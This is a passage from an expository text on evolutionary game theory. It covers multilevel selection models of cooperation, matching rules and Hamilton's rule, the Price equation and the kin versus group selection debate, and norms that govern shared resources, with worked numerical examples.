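For example, let $\pi = 1$ and $G(x) = 3x - 2x^2$. Groups with 75% cooperators do best, with $G = 1.125$, compared with 1 for all-cooperator groups. With $\theta = 1$, the steady density is proportional to $x^{\lambda-2}e^{-2\lambda x}$. When $\lambda$ exceeds 2, the most common composition has a share of cooperators of

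$$\frac{\lambda - 2}{2\lambda},$$

which is 25% at $\lambda = 4$, 40% at $\lambda = 10$ and 49% at $\lambda = 100$. Even when competition between groups is overwhelmingly strong, the population concentrates on groups with 50% cooperators, which do exactly as well as all-cooperator groups, and not on the best groups with 75%.

The reason is that cooperators decline in every group, so a mixed group's earlier ancestors were more cooperative than its later ones. If a group is still mixed after a very long time, its line of descent has spent nearly all of that time close to full cooperation, copying itself at the rate $\lambda G(1)$. It passed through the most productive compositions only briefly, and this period does not lengthen as the total time grows, so it cannot raise the long-run growth rate.

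*Analysis of Multilevel Replicator Dynamics for General Two-Strategy Social Dilemmas* (Cooney, 2019) calls this limit the long shadow of lower-level selection. The most extreme case in Cooney's earlier work is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which groups do best with an even mix of cooperators and defectors. All-cooperator groups then do no better than all-defector groups, so $G(1) - G(0) = 0$ and competition between groups cannot sustain cooperation, however strong it is.

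The population can also end up with too much cooperation. Cooney and Mori show that when $G$ has a more complicated shape than these games produce, strong competition between groups can drive the population to full cooperation even though mixed groups would do better.

### Hawk–Dove and Stag Hunt

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, every mixed group ends up with only defectors if left alone. In Hawk–Dove, groups settle at a mixed equilibrium $x_{eq}$ instead, so highly cooperative groups have to outcompete groups at that mix. Cooney and Mori treat the groups above and below $x_{eq}$ as separate populations. Those below it drift up towards $x_{eq}$, and those above it behave as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, except that they drift down to $x_{eq}$ and not to zero. The threshold becomes

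$$\lambda^* = \frac{\theta\,\pi(1)}{G(1) - G(x_{eq})}.$$

Suppose the raiders and traders from the earlier example are now households within societies, and $x$ is the share of traders. Raiders' advantage is $\pi(x) = 3x - 2$, so a society left alone settles at two thirds traders, with an average payoff of $2/3$. A society made up only of traders averages 1. With $\theta = 1$, the threshold for $\lambda$ is $1/(1 - \tfrac23) = 3$. Below it, every society ends up with one third raiders, as if societies did not compete. At $\lambda = 6$, the average payoff rises to $5/6$, and the societies have different shares of traders, all above two thirds.

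In the Stag Hunt, any amount of competition between groups is enough for cooperation to take over, provided that a positive fraction of groups start above the tipping point. Cooperation spreads by itself inside these groups, so they don't lose cooperators while they compete. In the earlier example, a group tips towards stag when more than one third of its members hunt stag. All-stag groups earn 3 and all-hare groups earn 1. Suppose 1% of groups start above the tipping point. Once all groups have settled, their shares follow the ordinary replicator equation with constant fitness. The all-stag groups then need roughly 230 years to reach half of the population if $\lambda = 1$, or 2,300 years if competition is weaker, with $\lambda = 0.1$.

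Selection between groups is therefore much more effective when it acts on customs that are each stable within a group than when it acts to maintain a behaviour that is always becoming rarer within groups. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson had reached the same conclusion for finite populations, assuming that groups reach equilibrium internally much faster than they compete with one another.

### When groups also differ in their institutions

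Groups may also differ in a lasting feature that affects competition inside them, such as having a police force. Cooney and Mori give each kind of group its own functions $G_j$ and $\pi_j$. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, the long-run growth rate of each kind is the larger of $\lambda G_j(1) - \theta_j\pi_j(1)$ and $\lambda G_j(0)$. The kind with the highest rate takes over the population.

For example, suppose lenient societies have $\pi = 1$ and $G = x$. Strict societies police defectors, which lowers $G$ to $0.9x$ but cuts the defectors' advantage $\pi$ to 0.2. With $\theta = 1$ for both kinds, the long-run growth rates are $\lambda - 1$ for lenient societies and $0.9\lambda - 0.2$ for strict ones. The strict societies win if $\lambda$ is below 8, although an all-cooperator society would do better without police. The lenient societies win if $\lambda$ is above 8, because competition between societies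 is then strong enough to keep defectors down without policing.

The two kinds of group can coexist only if their growth rates are exactly equal, as with types of constant fitness under the ordinary replicator equation. So competition inside groups can keep cooperators and defectors together indefinitely, but it does not by itself preserve different kinds of group. Preserving them still requires a kind's growth rate to fall as it becomes more common, as happens with firms in separate niches.

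### Why the ranking of groups is no longer enough

The theorem that all monotone selection dynamics have the same rest points does not extend to selection at two levels. Doubling every group's growth rate from $G = x$ to $G = 2x$ preserves the ranking of groups but lowers the value of $\lambda$ above which cooperators persist from 1 to $1/2$ (with $\pi = \theta = 1$). At $\lambda = 0.75$, the population settles at an average of one third cooperators with the doubled growth rates and at none with the original ones.

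When a single population is at equilibrium, all types present are equally fit, and rescaling fitness leaves them equally fit. In a steady distribution of groups, however, highly cooperative groups always grow faster than average, and the drift inside groups offsets their growth, so doubling only one of these effects upsets the balance.

The equilibrium can change even when the threshold does not. Changing the growth rate from $G = x$ to $G = x^2$ keeps the ranking of groups and leaves $G(0)$ and $G(1)$ unchanged. But at $\lambda = 4$, the average share of cooperators rises from 75% to about 86%, because mixed groups now grow more slowly relative to all-cooperator groups.

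The rule of imitation inside groups matters for the same reason. If members copy one another twice as fast, the paths and rest points of an isolated group stay the same, but the threshold for the whole population doubles. One therefore has to know which societies outgrow which, which behaviour spreads inside them, and also how fast each of these happens.

### Contests between pairs of groups

In the pairwise contests of *Steady-State and Dynamical Behavior of a PDE Model of Multilevel Selection*, a copy of the winning group replaces the loser, as in a war or a takeover battle. If $\rho(x,y)$ is the probability that a group with a fraction $x$ of cooperators beats one with a fraction $y$, the term for competition between groups becomes

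$$\lambda\,u(t,x)\left[2\int_0^1 \rho(x,y)\,u(t,y)\,dy - 1\right].$$

The bracket is a group's chance of winning its next contest minus its chance of losing it.

Some victory rules lead back to the earlier equation. Boyd and colleagues assumed in a simulation of cultural evolution that $\rho(x,y) = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12(x-y)$. The bracket then equals $x$ minus the average share of cooperators, which is the case $G = x$. For other rules, the proposed threshold in the Prisoner's Dilemma is

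$$\lambda^* = \frac{\theta\,\pi(1)}{\rho(1,0) - \rho(0,1)}.$$

Defectors provably take over below this value if no pairing of groups is more lopsided than all cooperators against all defectors. Numerical solutions support the conjecture that cooperation survives above this value.

The denominator is at most 1, so $\lambda$ must be greater than $\theta\pi(1)$ even if all-cooperator groups always defeat all-defector groups. If defectors gain one percentage point a year and $\theta = 1$, each group has to fight more than one contest a century, with the loser disappearing completely each time.

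Two victory rules can favour the same group in every contest and still have different thresholds. Suppose the chance of victory is $\tfrac12\bigl(1 + \tanh(s[G(x)-G(y)])\bigr)$, where a larger $s$ makes the group with the higher payoff more likely to win. With $G = x$ and $\pi = \theta = 1$, the threshold is about 2.2 for $s = 0.5$ and 1.04 for $s = 2$, so cooperation needs about half as many contests at the larger $s$.

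The limit set by individual selection seems to apply here as well. Any well-behaved steady distribution must win a fraction

$$\frac12 - \frac{\theta\,\pi(1)}{2\lambda}$$

of its contests against all-cooperator groups, and therefore less than half. With Boyd's rule, $\theta = \pi = 1$ and $\lambda = 4$, it wins three eighths. As $\lambda$ grows, the steady population gets closer to being an even match for all-cooperator groups but never becomes the favourite. The Stag Hunt result also carries over, so any positive rate of contests leads to full cooperation.

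*Exploring the Evolution of Altruistic Punishment with a PDE Model* (2024) applies the same kind of contest to groups in which cooperators give up some of their own payoff to punish defectors. As punishment gets stronger, the long-run average payoff can rise over one range of punishment strengths and fall over another.

These results assume that groups never change in size or number and that the winning group replaces the loser with an exact copy of itself. For example, a conquering society would have to reproduce its own mix of cooperators and defectors in the territory it takes over.

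### Groups that split, die out or have neighbours

Real groups are finite, so chance also changes their composition. In Cooney's derivation, this effect adds a term proportional to $1/N$ for groups of $N$ members, which vanishes as groups grow. *Two level natural selection with a quasi-stationarity approach* (2019) describes this smooth limit alongside another from Luo and Mattingly, in which selection gets weaker as groups become larger and more numerous, and the population keeps fluctuating at random however large it is. Random changes can make a group more cooperative than any of its ancestors, which is impossible under the two-level equation.

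Splitting has a similar effect. Suppose a group of 100 people, half of them cooperators, splits in two, and each member chooses a side by tossing a coin. The share of cooperators in each new group will typically differ from 50% by about 5 percentage points. For a group of 10,000, the typical difference is half a point. Small groups that split often can therefore replenish the supply of highly cooperative groups more than large societies that divide at random.

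In *A dynamical model of two-level selection* (Simon, 2010), groups grow, split and die out at rates that depend on the state of the whole population. The equilibria are often complicated mixtures of groups that differ in size, age and level of cooperation, so a steady state may exist without a simple formula like those above.

In *Simulation of group selection models*, Fog (2026) asks whether selection between groups could have produced genetic altruism under realistic conditions. The simulations cover several mechanisms, including the extinction of isolated groups, migration between groups and wars over territory. Altruism prevails only under very restrictive conditions. Some species, such as the social insects, meet these conditions, but human ancestors probably did not. Fog concludes that human altruism could not have evolved without cultural mechanisms such as norms, punishment and leadership.

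In the territorial model of Fog's *Computer simulation of biological evolution in structured populations*, altruists fight for their group and egoists do not. Groups with many altruists conquer land from their neighbours, grow and eventually split. Altruism can spread this way, but only with unrealistic parameter values. In another model, a gene that makes members keep outsiders away spreads first, and altruism then spreads where that gene is common because fewer egoists can enter. The two-level equation leaves out migration, which makes it more favourable to cooperation than most real populations would be.

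Fog also criticises recent mathematical models, including those based on game theory, for making unrealistic assumptions to suit particular methods, and writes that all quantitative models count against group selection in human evolution. The first criticism is fair, but the second claim is too strong. The two-level equation gives the strength of selection that would be sufficient, but does not show whether human groups ever reached it. Fog's negative result also concerns only genes, and habits and institutions can spread much faster than genes.

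Location also affects the outcome. *Evolution of cooperation in spatially structured group-selection models* (Ispolatov, Simon and Doebeli, 2026) simulates 1,000 groups of about 100 members each, arranged in a ring. Individuals play a Prisoner's Dilemma inside their group, and each group plays one against its two neighbours, using its average level of cooperation as its strategy. If everyone could meet everyone, cooperation would lose at both levels, because a group that gives less to other groups always has a higher payoff.

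At each step, one group splits and one of its halves replaces a neighbour. If successful groups split more often but replace a random neighbour, cooperation disappears even without any competition inside the groups. Successful groups tend to have cooperative neighbours, so their offspring mostly replace other cooperative groups. If the offspring replace the neighbour with the lower payoff instead, cooperation can survive, even with moderate competition inside the groups. Cooperation needs this selection among neighbours to survive, but whether successful groups split more often makes little difference.

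More random splitting raises the level of cooperation because it makes groups differ more. Stronger competition inside groups lowers the level of cooperation. On a square grid of 2,500 groups, doubling the strength of this competition reduced the average level of cooperation from 0.59 to 0.51.

### When people imitate only members of their own group

Groups can affect the outcome even if they never copy or replace one another, because people may imitate only members of their own group. *Group-Level Imitation May Stabilize Cooperation* (Bousseyroux, Zérah and Benzaquen, 2025) studies a game played by two groups. Cooperators pay into a common fund, defectors benefit without paying, and *loners* stay out for a fixed payoff. The players in each round come from both groups, but people compare payoffs only within their own group.

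If everyone belonged to a single group, the population would cycle around its equilibrium forever. Defectors do well when there are many cooperators, and loners do well when there are many defectors. When most people are loners, each game has few enough participants that cooperation is advantageous again.

When there are two groups, each strategy earns the same in both, so the ratio rule for the replicator equation implies that the ratio of cooperators to defectors grows at the same rate in both. If that ratio is four times as high in one group as in the other, it stays four times as high. The same is true of the ratio of cooperators to loners. The equilibrium shares in the whole population are still unique, but many combinations of shares in the two groups produce them, and the starting ratios determine which combination is possible.

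The starting ratios also determine stability. In one simulation, the first group has 70% of the population and starts with 20% cooperators, 14% defectors and 66% loners, while the second starts with 55%, 10% and 35%. Both groups spiral in to constant shares. If they start with 30%, 40% and 30% in the first group and 10%, 80% and 10% in the second, they spiral outwards and come close to losing each strategy in turn. Bousseyroux and colleagues find that a group in which one strategy dominates at the start tends to prevent the population from settling. Imitation within groups can stabilise cooperation, but a population that settles has no more cooperators than it would have at the single-group equilibrium.

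In *Replicator population dynamics of group interactions*, Artiges, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues (2019) reverse the arrangement, so that people play only with members of their own group but may imitate anyone in the population. With two equal groups that both start out mixed, everyone ends up defecting. The only equilibria with partial cooperation require one group to consist entirely of cooperators. The cooperator share in the other group is then $(R-1)/(R+1)$, where $R$ is the factor by which the common fund multiplies contributions, or 60% when $R = 4$. At that share, defectors in the mixed group copy the higher-earning cooperators in the other group as often as cooperators in the mixed group copy its defectors. But a single defector in the all-cooperator group earns more than anyone else, and imitation then reduces cooperation in both groups.

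## What happens when groups are dissolved and re-formed?

The two-level equation describes groups that persist and copy themselves. In an older family of models, groups dissolve after a while and new ones form from the mixed population. The frequencies of the individuals' types then follow the ordinary replicator equation, with each type's fitness averaged over the groups its members join.

### From haystacks to trait groups

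Maynard Smith published the haystack model in 1964 in reply to the zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards, who had argued that animals limit their reproduction for the good of their group. In the model, timid and aggressive mice live in haystacks and later leave them to mix. In any haystack with both types, the aggressive mice displace the timid ones before the mixing, but a haystack with only timid mice sends out more offspring than one with aggressive mice.

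Suppose two randomly chosen mice found each haystack, and an all-timid haystack produces $K$ times as many mice as any other. Let $x$ be the share of timid mice. A timid founder has descendants only if its partner is also timid, so its expected output is $Kx/2$. An aggressive founder gets half of a haystack's ordinary output if its partner is aggressive and all of it if its partner is timid, which averages $(1+x)/2$. Timid mice therefore gain share only if

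$$x > \frac{1}{K-1}.$$

With $K = 4$, timid mice must start above one third of the population to spread. When they are rare, they die out because almost all their partners are aggressive. But if founders are often relatives, so that a rare timid mouse has a timid partner with probability $r$, timid mice can invade when $rK > 1$, which for $K = 4$ means $r > 1/4$.

Maynard Smith doubted that nature often meets such conditions. According to Sterelny's *Return of the group* (1996), he and the biologist George Williams both argued that the assumptions behind group selection look very implausible once spelled out. ProSocial World (2024), an organisation that promotes multilevel selection theory, separates two of Williams's claims. The first is that traits for the good of the group require selection between groups. The second is that such selection is almost always weaker than selection within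 groups, an empirical claim that could be wrong for some species.

The haystack model is especially unfavorable to timid mice because it assumes that they disappear completely from every mixed haystack. David Sloan Wilson's *trait-group* model of 1975 dropped this assumption. A trait group is a set of individuals who affect one another's fitness during some part of their lives, like larvae that feed on the same leaf. Defectors do better than cooperators in every mixed group, but the groups may dissolve long before the cooperators are gone.

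### Matching rules

To average fitness over groups, one needs to know how often each kind of group forms. A *matching rule* supplies this information. For groups of $n$ members, let $m_i(x)$ be the fraction of groups with $i$ cooperators when the cooperators' share of the whole population is $x$. The fractions must add up to 1, and the groups together must contain the right number of cooperators:

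$$\sum_i m_i(x) = 1, \qquad \sum_i \frac{i}{n}\,m_i(x) = x.$$

If a cooperator earns $C_i$ and a defector $D_i$ in a group with $i$ cooperators, their average fitnesses are

$$f_C(x) = \sum_i \frac{i\,m_i(x)}{n\,x}\,C_i, \qquad f_D(x) = \sum_i \frac{(n-i)\,m_i(x)}{n\,(1-x)}\,D_i.$$

The fraction in front of $C_i$ is the probability that a given cooperator is in a group of that kind. These averages go into the usual replicator equation, $dx/dt = x(1-x)(f_C - f_D)$.

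Nax and Rigos (2015), in *Assortativity evolving from social dilemmas*, use a simple matching rule for pairs. *Assortment*, written $r$, is the probability that a cooperator meets a cooperator minus the probability that a defector does. If $r$ is the same at every $x$, the fractions of pairs with two, one and no cooperators are

$$r x + (1-r)x^2, \qquad 2(1-r)x(1-x), \qquad r(1-x) + (1-r)(1-x)^2.$$

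Each member in effect meets its own type with probability $r$ and a random member of the population otherwise. When half the population cooperates and $r = 0.5$, three pairs in eight consist of two cooperators, compared with two in eight under random matching.

Each type again has a single fitness that depends only on the shares, so all monotone dynamics have the same rest points, unlike in selection at two levels. But squaring the payoffs earned in each group can move the rest points, because a type with a higher average payoff than another can have a lower average squared payoff.

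### Nash equilibrium with group selection

*Evolutionary Games with Group Selection* (Jensen and Rigos, 2014) extends the standard equilibrium concepts to any matching rule. A population state is a *Nash equilibrium with group selection* if no type has a higher average fitness under the matching rule than the types present. The fitness of an absent type is what its first few members would earn, and under assortment these members may meet one another even when their share is close to zero. An *evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) with group selection* satisfies the usual ESS condition with fitness averaged in the same way. Under random matching, both concepts reduce to the ordinary ones.

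Jensen and Rigos prove three results:

1. Every Nash equilibrium with group selection is a rest point of the dynamics.
2. Every stable rest point is a Nash equilibrium with group selection.
3. Every evolutionarily stable strategy with group selection is asymptotically stable.

The first two correspond to parts of the folk theorem. The earlier arguments for all three require only that fitnesses vary smoothly with the shares, so they also apply here if the matching rule is smooth. *Random and non-random mating populations* (2015) applies the same concepts to genes that bias their own inheritance.

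In *Evolutionary games and matching rules*, Jensen and Rigos (2018) also prove what they call "the second welfare theorem of evolution": the best state a population could reach is a Nash equilibrium under some matching rule. For groups of any size, some matching rule always leads to the highest possible average fitness.

Raiders and traders illustrate the theorem. No population can average more than 1 in that game, since a raider and a trader earn 2 between them, two traders also earn 2, and two raiders lose. A population of traders reaches this maximum, but raiders can invade it when groups meet at random. With assortment $r$, the raiders' advantage at a share $x$ becomes

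$$1 - 4r - 3(1-r)x.$$

At $r = 0.1$, the raiders' equilibrium share falls from 33% to 22%. When $r$ is 1/4 or more, they cannot invade, because too many of their encounters are with other raiders.

The theorem guarantees that a suitable matching rule exists, but populations may have no tendency to adopt it. Nax and Rigos model one way assortment could change, in which everyone votes for more or less assortment after each interaction. People tend to vote for more if they have just done well in a pair of like types, and for less if they have just done well in a mixed pair. In every stable outcome, assortment is either complete or absent, depending on the payoffs and the starting point. Nax and Rigos note that maintaining assortment does not reduce payoffs in their model, and that such a reduction could explain the intermediate levels found in reality.

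### A Prisoner's Dilemma with assortment

Suppose a cooperator lowers its own payoff by $c$ to raise its partner's by $b$, and each partner gets an extra payoff $d$ if both cooperate. This extra payoff is negative if a second helper adds less than the first, as when two people guard the same gate, and positive if the two efforts reinforce each other, as when two people lift a heavy load.

| Payoff to | from meeting a cooperator | from meeting a defector |
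|---|---|---|
| Cooperators | $b - c + d$ | $-c$ |
| Defectors | $b$ | $0$ |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma as long as $c$ is positive and greater than $d$, and two cooperators do better than two defectors. A cooperator meets another cooperator with probability $r + (1-r)x$, and a defector meets one with probability $(1-r)x$. Subtracting the defectors' average payoff from the cooperators' gives

$$f_C - f_D = rb - c + d\,\bigl(r + (1-r)x\bigr).$$

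With $d = 0$, cooperators gain share when $rb > c$. This is *Hamilton's rule*, which the biologist W. D. Hamilton published in 1964 to explain why animals help their relatives. Hamilton's $r$ is genetic relatedness, which is one half for full siblings because a rare gene that one sibling carries is also in the other with probability one half. Helping a sibling therefore spreads if the benefit is more than twice the cost.

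Hamilton's rule does not depend on the share $x$, so cooperators take over from any starting share if $rb$ exceeds $c$ and die out if $rb$ is less than $c$. An interior equilibrium exists only if $rb = c$, and then every state is an equilibrium. Assortment can therefore keep cooperators from dying out, but it does not make them coexist with defectors.

Cooperators and defectors can coexist if assortment depends on their shares. Suppose cooperators search harder for one another when they are rare, so that assortment $r$ falls as their share $x$ rises, according to $r = \tfrac12(1-x)$. With $b = 4$ and $c = 1$, cooperators gain share when $r$ is above $1/4$ and lose share when it is below, so the population settles at 50% cooperators.

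With constant $r$, coexistence requires a negative $d$. For $b = 4$, $c = 1$, $r = 0.5$ and $d = -1.5$, the cooperators' advantage is

$$f_C - f_D = 0.25 - 0.75x,$$

so there is a stable equilibrium at $x = 1/3$, where both types earn $2/3$ on average. Rare cooperators do well because half of their partners are cooperators, while defectors hardly ever meet one. As cooperators become more common, more of their help goes to partners who are already cooperating, for whom it is worth less.

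A positive $d$ produces a tipping point. For $b = 4$, $c = 1.6$, $r = 0.25$ and $d = 1.2$, the advantage is $-0.3 + 0.9x$. The equilibrium is again at $x = 1/3$, but it is unstable, so cooperators take over if $x$ starts above $1/3$ and defectors take over if it starts below.

The level of assortment determines which of these outcomes is possible. The table gives the ranges of $r$ for three games with $b = 4$.

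| Game | Defectors take over | Intermediate range | Cooperators take over |
|---|---|---|---|
| $c = 1$, $d = -1.5$ | $r < 0.40$ | 0.40 to 0.625: both types coexist | $r > 0.625$ |
| $c = 1$, $d = 0$ | $r < 0.25$ | none | $r > 0.25$ |
| $c = 1.6$, $d = 1.2$ | $r < 0.10$ | 0.10 to 0.31: the starting share decides | $r > 0.31$ |

Nax and Rigos find an intermediate range like the one in the last row for all Prisoner's Dilemmas in which cooperating instead of defecting lowers a player's payoff less when the partner cooperates.

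In groups of more than two, a single number for assortment may not be enough to predict whether a type spreads. Suppose the dam needs two builders in a trio, pays each member 3 and costs each builder 1. Suppose also that builders are rare, and that on average a quarter of a builder's partners are also builders. If half of the builders have exactly one other builder in their trio and the rest have none, a builder expects $\tfrac12 \cdot 3 - 1 = 0.5$, and building spreads. If instead a quarter of the builders are in trios made up entirely of builders and the rest have no builder partners, a builder expects $\tfrac14 \cdot 3 - 1 = -0.25$, and building dies out. Kristensen, Ohtsuki and Chisholm's *Ancestral social environments plus nonlinear benefits can explain cooperation in human societies* therefore uses a method that tracks genetic similarity among triplets, quadruplets and larger sets of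 members as well as pairs.

### The Price equation

George Price, who worked with Maynard Smith on animal conflict, published a formula in 1970 that separates a change in shares into two parts. van Veelen (2025), in *The general version of Hamilton’s rule*, gives it in a form that becomes, with groups of equal size as the units,

$$\bar w\,\Delta\bar x = \operatorname{Cov}(w, x) + E(w\,\Delta x).$$

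Here $x$ is a group's share of cooperators, $w$ is the average number of offspring per member, and a bar denotes the average over the whole population. The first term on the right is the change due to differences *between* groups, which is positive if groups with more cooperators have more offspring. The second is the average change *within* groups, with more weight on groups that have more offspring.

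Suppose there are two groups of equal size, one with 80% cooperators and the other with 20%. Each non-cooperator has 1 + 4x offspring, where x is the share of cooperators in its group. Each cooperator has one fewer because it helps others.

| | Mostly cooperators | Mostly defectors |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cooperators before | 80% | 20% |
| Offspring per cooperator | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| Offspring per defector | 4.2 | 1.8 |
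| Offspring per member | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| Share of cooperators after | 75.3% | 10% |

The cooperators' share falls in both groups but rises from 50% to 54.4% in the whole population, because the more cooperative group has more than twice as many offspring as the other. The between-group term is $0.27$ and the within-group term is $-0.16$. Dividing both by the average number of offspring, 2.5, gives a gain of 10.8 percentage points from differences between the groups and a loss of 6.4 points within them. Mirsky, in *Scientific American*, quotes David Sloan Wilson and Edward O. Wilson's rule of thumb that selfishness beats altruism within groups, while altruistic groups beat selfish groups.

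The gain lasts only if the groups dissolve soon enough and new, equally uneven groups form. If these two groups stayed apart, cooperators would peak at about 59% of the whole population after two generations and fall below 50% in the fifth.

The between-group term can be positive even when group membership does not affect reproduction. If one type has more offspring than the other regardless of who else is in the group, groups with more of that type grow faster, which makes the term positive. The Price equation also cannot predict the next generation without a matching rule, which specifies who will be grouped with whom.

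### Group selection or kin selection?

We can also describe the same two groups without referring to selection between groups. If we count each individual as a member of its own group, the average cooperator is in a group with 68% cooperators and the average defector is in one with 32%, so assortment is $r = 0.36$. Cooperators receive $0.36 \times 4 = 1.44$ more in benefits than defectors and lose 1 by cooperating, so their net advantage is $0.44$. Multiplying this by $\bar x(1-\bar x) = 0.25$ gives $0.11$, which equals the sum of the two terms in the Price equation.

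This agreement is central to the argument that group selection and kin selection are equivalent. Kin selection explains helping by its benefits to relatives, who are likely to carry the same genes. Cooperators meet other cooperators more often than defectors do precisely when groups differ in their composition, so a biologist can attribute the same change to differences between groups or to relatedness within them. Mirsky notes that groups of relatives differ more from one another, which strengthens selection between groups.

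In 1992, David Queller used the Price equation to argue that any group selection model can be restated in terms of *inclusive fitness*, which credits individuals with their effects on relatives, weighted by relatedness. Many critics of group selection concluded that the concept adds nothing. *The group selection–inclusive fitness equivalence claim* (van Veelen, 2020) says that defenders of group selection tended to accept the equivalence and replied only that it does not make group selection any less real.

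Part of the disagreement is about what "group selection" means. In 1976 Maynard Smith wanted to reserve the term for groups that reproduce and go extinct, according to the philosopher Samir Okasha, quoted in *Group Selection Update*, a post on the forum LessWrong. That definition would exclude trait groups.

The dispute is also partly mathematical, and it grew heated after Martin Nowak, Corina Tarnita and Edward O. Wilson attacked inclusive fitness theory in 2010. More than a hundred biologists signed a reply. Birch and Okasha (2015) write that people disagree about whether Hamilton's theory has failed or is stronger than ever. The two sides disagree partly because they measure $b$ and $c$ differently.

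Those who consider Hamilton's rule fully general fit a linear regression of individuals' fitness on their own behaviour and their partners' behaviour, and call the two slopes cost and benefit. With these definitions, $rb > c$ always gives the right direction of change. But in the game with $d = -1.5$ and $r = 0.5$, the fitted benefit falls from 3.5 to 3 as cooperators go from rare to common, and the fitted cost rises from 1.5 to 2, even though the game itself stays the same. At one third cooperators, the benefit is $10/3$ and the cost $5/3$, so $rb = c$, as it should at equilibrium. Because the fitted values depend on the share of cooperators, one cannot measure them in one population and use them to predict what will happen in another.

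*Limitations of inclusive fitness* (Allen, Nowak and Wilson, 2013) adds that the regression method fails to distinguish correlation from causation. For example, if carriers of a gene merely seek out successful partners, the regression counts the partners' success as a benefit that the gene provides.

The other side defines cost and benefit by what would happen if one individual changed its behaviour, and under this definition Hamilton's rule can fail. In the same game at one third cooperators, switching to cooperation costs an average of 1.5 and gives the partner an average of 3.5. Since half of 3.5 is more than 1.5, the rule predicts that cooperators will spread, but the population is at a stable equilibrium. In *Can Hamilton’s rule be violated?*, van Veelen (2018) finds such failures at mixed equilibria when a second cooperator adds less than the first. When cooperators reinforce each other,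 as with a positive $d$, the rule also fails in some states, but selection moves the population away from them, so biologists studying populations at equilibrium would not see these failures.

Van Veelen's 2025 paper offers a way to settle this part of the dispute. For the game with the extra payoff $d$, van Veelen gives the condition

$$r\,b + r_{1,1}\,d > c, \qquad r_{1,1} = r + (1-r)x,$$

which Queller had already proposed in 1985. It is the cooperators' advantage from above, rearranged. Other ways in which fitness can depend on behaviour lead to other rules with more terms. Every one of these rules gives the right direction of change in every case, if one fits its coefficients by regression. So does a rule that ignores partners altogether and counts their effects as part of an individual's own cost. Being always right is therefore no reason to prefer Hamilton's version. Van Veelen proposes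 choosing the rule whose costs and benefits stay constant when the population changes. Allen (2025), in *Embracing the complexity of cooperation*, welcomes this approach but notes that it does not predict the outcome of selection either, because the change in shares is an input to the regression.

There are also direct counterexamples to the claim that any group selection model can be restated in terms of inclusive fitness. van Veelen, García and colleagues (2012), in *Group selection and inclusive fitness are not equivalent*, tested Queller's result on a simple model and found that it did not hold. van Veelen, Luo and Simon (2014), in *A simple model of group selection that cannot be analyzed with inclusive fitness*, found that inclusive fitness always gives the right prediction in their models only if the definition of relatedness changes continuously with the models' parameters. Relatedness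 then has infinitely many definitions and loses its meaning. They also found the population's path over time by solving a partial differential equation, and showed that inclusive fitness cannot give that path.

The two-level equation shows why the second obstacle arises. With $\pi = 1$ and $G = x$, the average share of cooperators rises exactly when $(1+\lambda)r > 1$, which for $\lambda = 4$ means $r > 1/5$. If groups start evenly spread over all compositions, half of all individuals are cooperators and $r = 1/3$, so cooperation increases. The increase stops when 75% of individuals are cooperators, where $r$ has fallen to $1/5$. Now suppose half of the groups start with 21% cooperators and the other half with 79%. The average and $r$ are practically the same as before, and so is the initial rate of increase. But no group is close to full cooperation, so defectors eventually take over. Relatedness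 gives the direction of change at each moment, but predicting later changes requires following the whole distribution of groups.

The equivalence therefore holds for temporary groups in which each cooperator adds the same amount whatever the others do. For other models, it holds only as a description of change that has already happened. Hamilton's rule with constant $b$, $c$ and $r$ does little to explain coexistence, since it predicts the same direction of change at every share of cooperators.

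Van Veelen's 2020 paper also distinguishes kin selection from Hamilton's rule. Kin selection is a process in which like meets like because they share ancestors, while Hamilton's rule is a formula that may or may not describe the process correctly. People who hold the same norm may have inherited it from the same person, which resembles kinship. If they instead sought one another out because they already agreed, there is no kin selection, but Hamilton's rule still correctly predicts whether the norm will spread, provided the payoffs are linear.

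## Does selection among societies and their norms work this way?

The replicator equation applies to societies only if the differences between them last, affect how well each society does, and are copied by new societies or by existing ones that imitate others. *Cultural group selection* is competition between groups whose differences people pass on by learning. *Evidence of cultural group selection in territorial lobstering in Maine* gives examples of how practices might spread among gangs of lobster fishers, each with its own territory. A gang can see the aerials on its neighbours' boats and start using radios too. Other gangs can't see a good bookkeeping system, but it can still spread if gangs without one tend to fail and gangs with one expand.

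Norms of restraint are harder to explain. A gang that limits its catch does better as a whole, but each member would earn more by ignoring the limit. Unless something offsets this incentive, restraint declines inside every gang, as cooperation does in the two-level equation. The first question is therefore whether a norm can survive inside a single group.

### A norm against overusing a forest

Sethi and Somanathan (1996), in *The Evolution of Social Norms in Common Property Resource Use*, model a community that shares a resource such as a forest or a fishery. The types are individuals' strategies. *Defectors* put a high effort $h$ into harvesting. *Cooperators* put in a lower effort $l$ and ignore what others do. *Enforcers* also put in $l$, and each of them punishes every defector, which costs the defector $\delta$ and the enforcer $\gamma$. With $n$ villagers and shares $x_C$, $x_D$ and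 $x_E$, the payoffs are

$$f_C = lR, \qquad f_D = hR - \delta n\,x_E, \qquad f_E = lR - \gamma n\,x_D,$$

where $R$ is the net return to a unit of effort. It falls as total effort rises but always stays positive. People copy strategies that earn more, so the shares follow the replicator equation.

The population is at rest if everyone defects. It is also at rest with any mix of cooperators and enforcers but no defectors, because enforcers then have nobody to punish and both types earn $lR$. A mix of defectors and enforcers can be at rest too. The population cannot be at rest with all three types present, because enforcers earn less than cooperators whenever there is a defector to punish.

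To see which of these states are stable, suppose overuse brings a defector an extra payoff $(h-l)R$ of 1, whatever the share of each type, although in the full model this payoff varies with total effort. Let $\delta n = 4$ and $\gamma n = 1$. When everyone defects, a lone cooperator gives up the extra 1, and a lone enforcer gives it up too and loses another 1 by punishing the others, so neither can spread. The all-defector state is asymptotically stable, and Sethi and Somanathan show that this is true for all parameter values.

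In a village without defectors, a newcomer who defects gains 1 and loses $4x_E$. Defectors therefore cannot invade if more than a quarter of the villagers are enforcers. In general, the norm resists invasion if

$$x_E > \frac{(h-l)R}{\delta n}.$$

The remaining rest point, with 60% defectors and 40% enforcers, is unstable because cooperators can invade it. So the village ends up with either defectors only or a mix of cooperators and enforcers, depending on the starting shares.

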